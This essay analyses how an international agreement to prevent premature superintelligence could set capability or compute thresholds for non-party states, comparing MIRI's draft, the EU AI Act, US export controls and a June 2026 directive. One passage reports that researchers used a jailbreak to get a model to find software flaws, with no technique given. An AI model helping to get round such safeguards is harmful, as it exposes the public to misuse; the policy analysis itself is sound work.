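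### Members who fear being overtaken

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. One objection is that cautious states would give up their lead and reckless ones would overtake them.

A MIRI post from November 2025 responds to this objection and accepts much of it. If a member has its own computing hardware and isn't sure that others can stop an outside project, it may abandon the agreement and join the race. Companies bound by the rules may also lobby against joining if outside competitors can undercut them.

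A non-party can therefore endanger the agreement while its systems are still worse than the members' and too weak to cause mass harm. The agreement may be at risk if even one important member believes the non-party will soon be ahead.

MIRI's main answer is to deny advanced chips to states outside the agreement. It thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to make up for the members' advantage through better algorithms. This seems optimistic next to MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, published a month later, which implies that a hundredfold advantage in compute would last less than two years. However, a state cut off from other countries' research should progress more slowly.

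Members are safe from being overtaken only if they can detect a non-party's programme, agree on a response and make it work before the non-party passes them. Suppose the members have stopped at an agreed cap, and a non-party 15 points below it on some index secretly begins a large training programme. The members take three months to detect it, two to agree on a response and six to stop the programme by cutting off chips and trade, a total of eleven months.

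| | Non-party gains 15 points a year | Non-party gains 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it overtakes | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time members need | 11 months | 11 months |
| Result | Members have 1 month to spare | Members are 5 months late |
| Smallest safe gap | About 14 points | About 28 points |

A relative threshold for this danger should therefore depend on how fast the non-party is advancing and how fast the members can act. Better intelligence that cut detection time from three months to one would help, but the members would still be three months late in the faster case. MIRI's draft provides for inspections within 24 hours, but a state that never joined has not agreed to admit inspectors.

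Sabotage would make more difference here. If the members agreed to act in month 5 and immediately sabotaged the faster programme, delaying it by six months, the programme would be due to overtake them in month 12 instead of month 6. Their other measures would have stopped it by month 11. Sabotage too weak to deter a determined state could still give the members enough time, provided the state did not respond by going to war.

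### Automating AI research

The example assumes that the non-party progresses at a steady rate, but automated AI research could speed it up. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A non-party that went from 15 points a year to 150 would close a 15-point gap in about five weeks, well before the members in the example had detected anything.

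Automated research could also widen the gap. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders could run more and better automated researchers than anyone else. If the leaders automated research six months before a non-party and then progressed at ten times the ordinary rate, they would make five years of ordinary progress before the non-party could automate its own. The lag would still be six months, but the non-party would be far less able to compete.

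Automated AI research is a fixed capability that is dangerous partly because it affects relative position. Leaders who use it extend their lead, but if an agreement stops them from using it, the first non-party to acquire it may overtake them. Members could therefore sensibly set an absolute threshold for this capability even if they judge military rivalry by a relative one.

### How strong the feedback is in 2026

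AI already does a large share of the work at leading developers. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic has also reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which daily spending on AI per researcher rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August.

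None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. An engineer can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and spending measures use rather than results. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think AI is finding only the easy improvements.

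A METR test gives some support to this view. It used a public contest in which people had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder, METR let six AI models continue from a late stage, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small gains. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human researchers would cost about $2,500 for each further one per cent gain.

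Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any additional people or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1:

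(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on that scale has to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that each point raises it by about 9%, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents appeared.

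On these figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise a model by about 4.5 points, which would increase research effort by about half. Research effort would have to double to keep efficiency improving at the same rate, so the rest of the increase must come from more people and chips.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the feedback is already strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure also seems to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors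 call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even strong feedback might not help a non-party much if it has few chips. Automated researchers still have to run experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with 10% going to final training runs. Barnett's finding that eight chips would have been enough for about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied suggests that a lack of chips may limit a non-party less than this estimate implies. The gains could also be narrow. AI might become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without improving nearly as much at military planning.

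Members can't assume that a non-party which automates its research will overtake them, but if they wait to find out, it might be too late to respond. They should therefore set the threshold below full automation, at a level where they would still have time to stop a non-party before it overtook them. Members will struggle to measure when a non-party reaches that level, because even leading American developers don't publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems that do research. It is easier to estimate how many chips the non-party could use for research, which limits both the experiments and the copies of those systems that it can run.

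## How laws, export controls and treaty drafts set the line

Governments and companies have written rules for deciding which AI systems need special treatment. Most apply to developers and exporters, not to foreign states, but members of an agreement would probably borrow from them when deciding which outsiders to worry about. Some rules use fixed numbers, some compare systems with the frontier, and some do both.

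### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses both relative and absolute tests. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, mainly those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. However, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, regardless of what the most advanced models can do at the time.

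When GPT-4 passed that compute threshold in 2023, it was among the most capable models, so it met both the absolute and the relative test. Newer models have since overtaken it, but it is still above the threshold. The threshold also excludes strong but efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which Epoch AI estimates took less than half that much compute.

The European Commission can correct such errors, and the presumption's reliability depends on how well it does so. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, accept a developer's argument that a model above it exceptionally poses none, or change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

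The EU AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It doesn't cover a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use, which members of an agreement would find hardest to judge.

An American framework issued under President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also relies on comparison. According to the Center for American Progress, it covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". If "today" means the date of publication, the threshold is fixed and more models will reach it over time, but if it means the date of assessment, the threshold rises with the frontier. An agreement that used similar wording would have to specify which date it meant.

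### A one-year window

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information inspect frontier AI developers. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The proposal concentrates on closed models because open-weight models raise different problems, but members of an agreement judging a state outside it would have to include open-weight models too.

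When progress slows, a window measured in time covers a narrower range of capability. Suppose the best score on some index rose from 145 to 160 over the past year. The definition then covers every system at 145 or above. If the best score rose only from 158 to 160, the definition covers only systems at 158 or above. A system scoring 150 would be covered in the first case but not the second, even though its capabilities are the same. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

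The definition would be least useful if the members agreed to a halt, though that kind of agreement most needs a way to judge outsiders. Once the members had stayed at 160 for a year, the frontier of a year ago would also be 160, so a non-party at 155 would fall outside the definition until it reached 160.

The definition also misses systems that score poorly in general but are dangerous in one field. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could set one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, and cover any system that meets at least one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly does this. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, and the comparison can use tests of high-risk capabilities as well as ordinary benchmarks.

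### Company thresholds and competitor clauses

Leading developers use fixed capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Some have reserved the right to relax those safeguards in response to competitors' actions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision.

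Such a clause does not change the capability threshold. A model that counted as "High" before the competitor's release still does, but it may need less protection. On a marginal-risk argument, guarding a model achieves less if criminals can already use a similarly dangerous one.

OpenAI's conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't rule it out. Suppose two careful developers have similar clauses and a third, in a non-party state, releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. Each careful developer has to keep its safeguards stronger than the third's but not the other's, so both could weaken theirs considerably. A non-party could therefore reduce protection inside the agreement without breaking any rule. Members could prevent this by requiring safeguards at each capability level, whatever outsiders release.

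### American policy on chips

American export controls are a closer parallel to judging a non-party, because they target other states. Before 2022 the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" and rejected it. He said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

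The older policy was a relative threshold with a fixed gap. Rivals could buy better chips as American chips improved, provided they stayed about two generations behind. The newer policy doesn't define a gap at which a rival counts as safely behind, so it is more a goal for competition between states than a test of danger.

In practice, officials have used fixed technical limits to pursue the larger lead. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the main limit in force in January 2025 as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with a lower limit for chips that pack their performance into a small area. TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. As long as the limit stays the same, the gap between the best chip a rival can buy and the best one on sale in America grows with each generation.

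The policy has since become less strict. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The change applies to Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, on conditions that include adequate American supply and independent testing. This partly restores the sliding scale, since China may get good chips but not the best. But the notice names a particular chip, so the limit will rise only if officials revise the notice.

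### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to the parameters of AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the rule, which required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The rule had exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

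The rule did not control open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if training them had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. ArentFox Schiff explains that if the best open-weight model had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would not have controlled a closed model trained with fewer, so the effective threshold would have risen from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶.

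The exemption rests on the same idea of marginal risk, since foreigners could already download a better model. But the threshold could rise without anyone checking whether the newly exempt models were harmless, and a developer in a rival state could have raised it by publishing a strong model.

It is also unclear how the models should be compared. The Bureau's summary compares how powerful they are, while ArentFox Schiff describes a comparison of training operations. If an open-weight model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly outperformed a closed model trained with more operations, the closed model would be exempt under the first comparison but still controlled under the second.

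The rule never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule was formally rescinded only when a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, which also removed the control on model parameters.

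The replacement focuses on chips and remote access to them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days at full speed.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

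The government cited national security, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find software flaws. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single source for another possible reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this issue with the company.

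Anthropic's defence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) was relative. The company reports that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but if they are correct, the jailbreak gave foreigners nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

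The company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its four criteria are how many tasks a jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, how easy it is to find, and how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. As public models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower on the last criterion, even if it helps an attacker as much as before.

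On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, explaining in its letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

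The legal basis was contested. The department relied partly on a power to keep items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had long said in published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not one. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

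The directive named two models without setting a threshold, so other developers could not tell whether their next model would need a licence. Naming models can be quick in an emergency, and it covers the use of leaders' hosted models, which chip controls miss. But members of an agreement could not apply this approach consistently to several non-parties, and those states would not know how to avoid restrictions.

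### MIRI's draft agreement

Of all these rules, MIRI's draft sets the lowest line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains its main limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers must declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get approval in advance. The agreement's governing body can monitor these runs and pause them.
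- Post-training an existing model may use no more than 10²³ FLOP.

The draft lets people keep using models made before the agreement, including those above the limit, so members would still have their best models for defence. It also allows exemptions for work such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and lets members change the numerical limits.

MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous system might be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and inspectors can check the amount by monitoring chips. MIRI accepts that compute is only a rough guide to capability, particularly since extra compute after pre-training can also improve a model.

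The ban starts well below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute it takes to create superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Researchers can predict how a model's error on unseen text falls as training compute grows, but it is hard to tell from that error what the model will be able to do. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks today's best models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but may be close, so it prefers a cautious limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and a run at the limit would cost only about $1 million.

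MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may be less cautious by the time it applies, because MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would match one that needs 9 × 10²⁴ today. If it falls tenfold each year, the same model would match one that needs 10²⁶, and the limit would allow models nearly as capable as those at the frontier when the agreement was drafted.

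Detecting violations also becomes harder at this scale. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations if each ran at its peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, or five years at a more realistic 40% of peak. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic could halve either time. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in 12 days at peak speed or about a month at 40%, so the ban depends mainly on finding larger clusters.

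Sixteen chips could reach 10²² FLOP in little more than a week at peak speed. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters this small. It is therefore betting that nobody can build superintelligence with fewer than 10²² FLOP, even using algorithms developed in secret, and that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts.

### The draft's terms for outsiders

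The draft's compute limits bind only members, and its main restraint on non-parties is denying them advanced chips. It also lets members take "protective actions" when they have credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is building or about to build superintelligence. These actions can include sabotage and military force, but the draft treats them as a last resort and calls for trying measures such as trade restrictions first, except in emergencies.

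Protective action therefore has an absolute threshold, which concerns superintelligence rather than weaker systems that can help make weapons. A state outside the agreement whose models passed CB-1 but were far from superintelligence would not trigger protective action. Members worried about biological attack would need a separate rule.

The members' 10²⁴ limit would not correspond to the same level of capability if they applied it to outsiders. The draft bans research into better algorithms, and monitors would allow large training runs to use only methods that existed before the agreement. If this works, the capability of a member's 10²⁴ model stays roughly fixed, while a non-party can keep improving its methods. If the non-party's efficiency improves tenfold a year, after two years its 10²⁴ model would match a member's 10²⁶ model.

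To hold outsiders to the same capability, members would have to lower the threshold for them to 10²³ after one year and 10²² after two. Inspectors struggle to monitor even members at that level.

### How the rules fail

| Rule | Wording in brief | Kind | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, definition | Matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models | Relative | Drops older models that can still do harm |
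| EU AI Act, presumption | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Fixed compute | Misses efficient models and includes outdated ones |
| Auditing proposal of Brundage and colleagues | No more than a year behind the best | Relative, measured in time | Covers few systems when progress slows |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Set capability levels, with safeguards that may change after a competitor's release | Absolute, with a relative exception | One careless developer can weaken others' safeguards |
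| US chip policy before 2022 | A couple of generations ahead | Relative | Lets rivals buy better chips every year |
| US chip policy from 2022 | As large a lead as possible | Relative, with no set gap | Never counts a rival as safely behind |
| US diffusion rule, 2025 | Closed models from 10²⁶ operations, unless an open-weight model is better | Fixed compute, with a relative exception | An open release can lift the control |
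| US directive, June 2026 | Licences for foreign access to two models | Named models | Gives no guide to other models |
| MIRI's draft | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring from 10²² | Fixed compute | Allows more capable models if algorithms improve |

Regulators can correct a fixed compute threshold by lowering it over time, but they have to guess how fast. If they cut it to a third each year while the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls to a tenth, then after three years the threshold has fallen by a factor of 27 and the compute needed by a factor of 1,000. The rule then permits models as capable as a threshold 37 times higher would have permitted at the start. If regulators cut too fast, the rule starts to cover small companies and hobbyists whose models pose no danger.

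A moving definition needs no such estimate, but it stops covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose the leaders build a model that gives novices real help with a known pathogen, and a non-party releases an equally capable open-weight model four months later. A rule with a one-year window covers the non-party's model for eight months. After that, the leaders' first such model is more than a year old and the non-party's model falls out of scope, although it still gives the same help to anyone who downloads it. The non-party may stay in scope because of its newer models, which makes the gap easy to overlook.

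As new models are released, a fixed threshold can end up covering some that it shouldn't, while a moving definition can drop older models that are still dangerous. Applying both to the same measure, as the EU does with its presumption, corrects only some of these errors. For example, an old, efficient model can be dangerous even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP and is far behind the frontier, and neither test would cover it.

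### A capability floor with reviews of defences

Members could instead set a fixed capability floor for each danger and raise it only when defences improve. A model at or above the floor would stay in scope however old it was, even if better models existed elsewhere. In the pathogen example, the open-weight model would remain in scope until members had shown that their screening, stockpiles and outbreak response could cope with the attacks it made possible.

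Members need to review the floor when the conditions behind it change, as well as on set dates. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Members could do the same for the floor. If they raised the floor for biology because most suppliers had begun to screen DNA orders, it would drop back as soon as a large supplier stopped. Reviews at fixed intervals would not be enough, since open-weight models trail leading models by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a new attack method appeared soon after an annual review, the floor could be unsafe for longer than that before the next one.

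This arrangement is more demanding than a compute threshold because members have to agree on how well their defences work. Some will have reasons to overrate them, such as wanting to sell chips to the non-party. Members could reduce that bias by requiring a successful trial against an older model before raising the floor, at least in fields such as cyber defence where a realistic trial is safe. Members with weaker defences will also want a lower floor, and a common floor would have to protect them too.

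Members also cannot test a non-party's secret models against a capability floor, and for loss of control even the first test may come too late. This problem led MIRI to choose compute instead. Even with a capability floor, a compute threshold would be useful as a reason to investigate a large training run before it finishes. Members would have to keep lowering the threshold, but a mistake in it would matter less if crossing it led to an investigation rather than directly to sanctions or sabotage.
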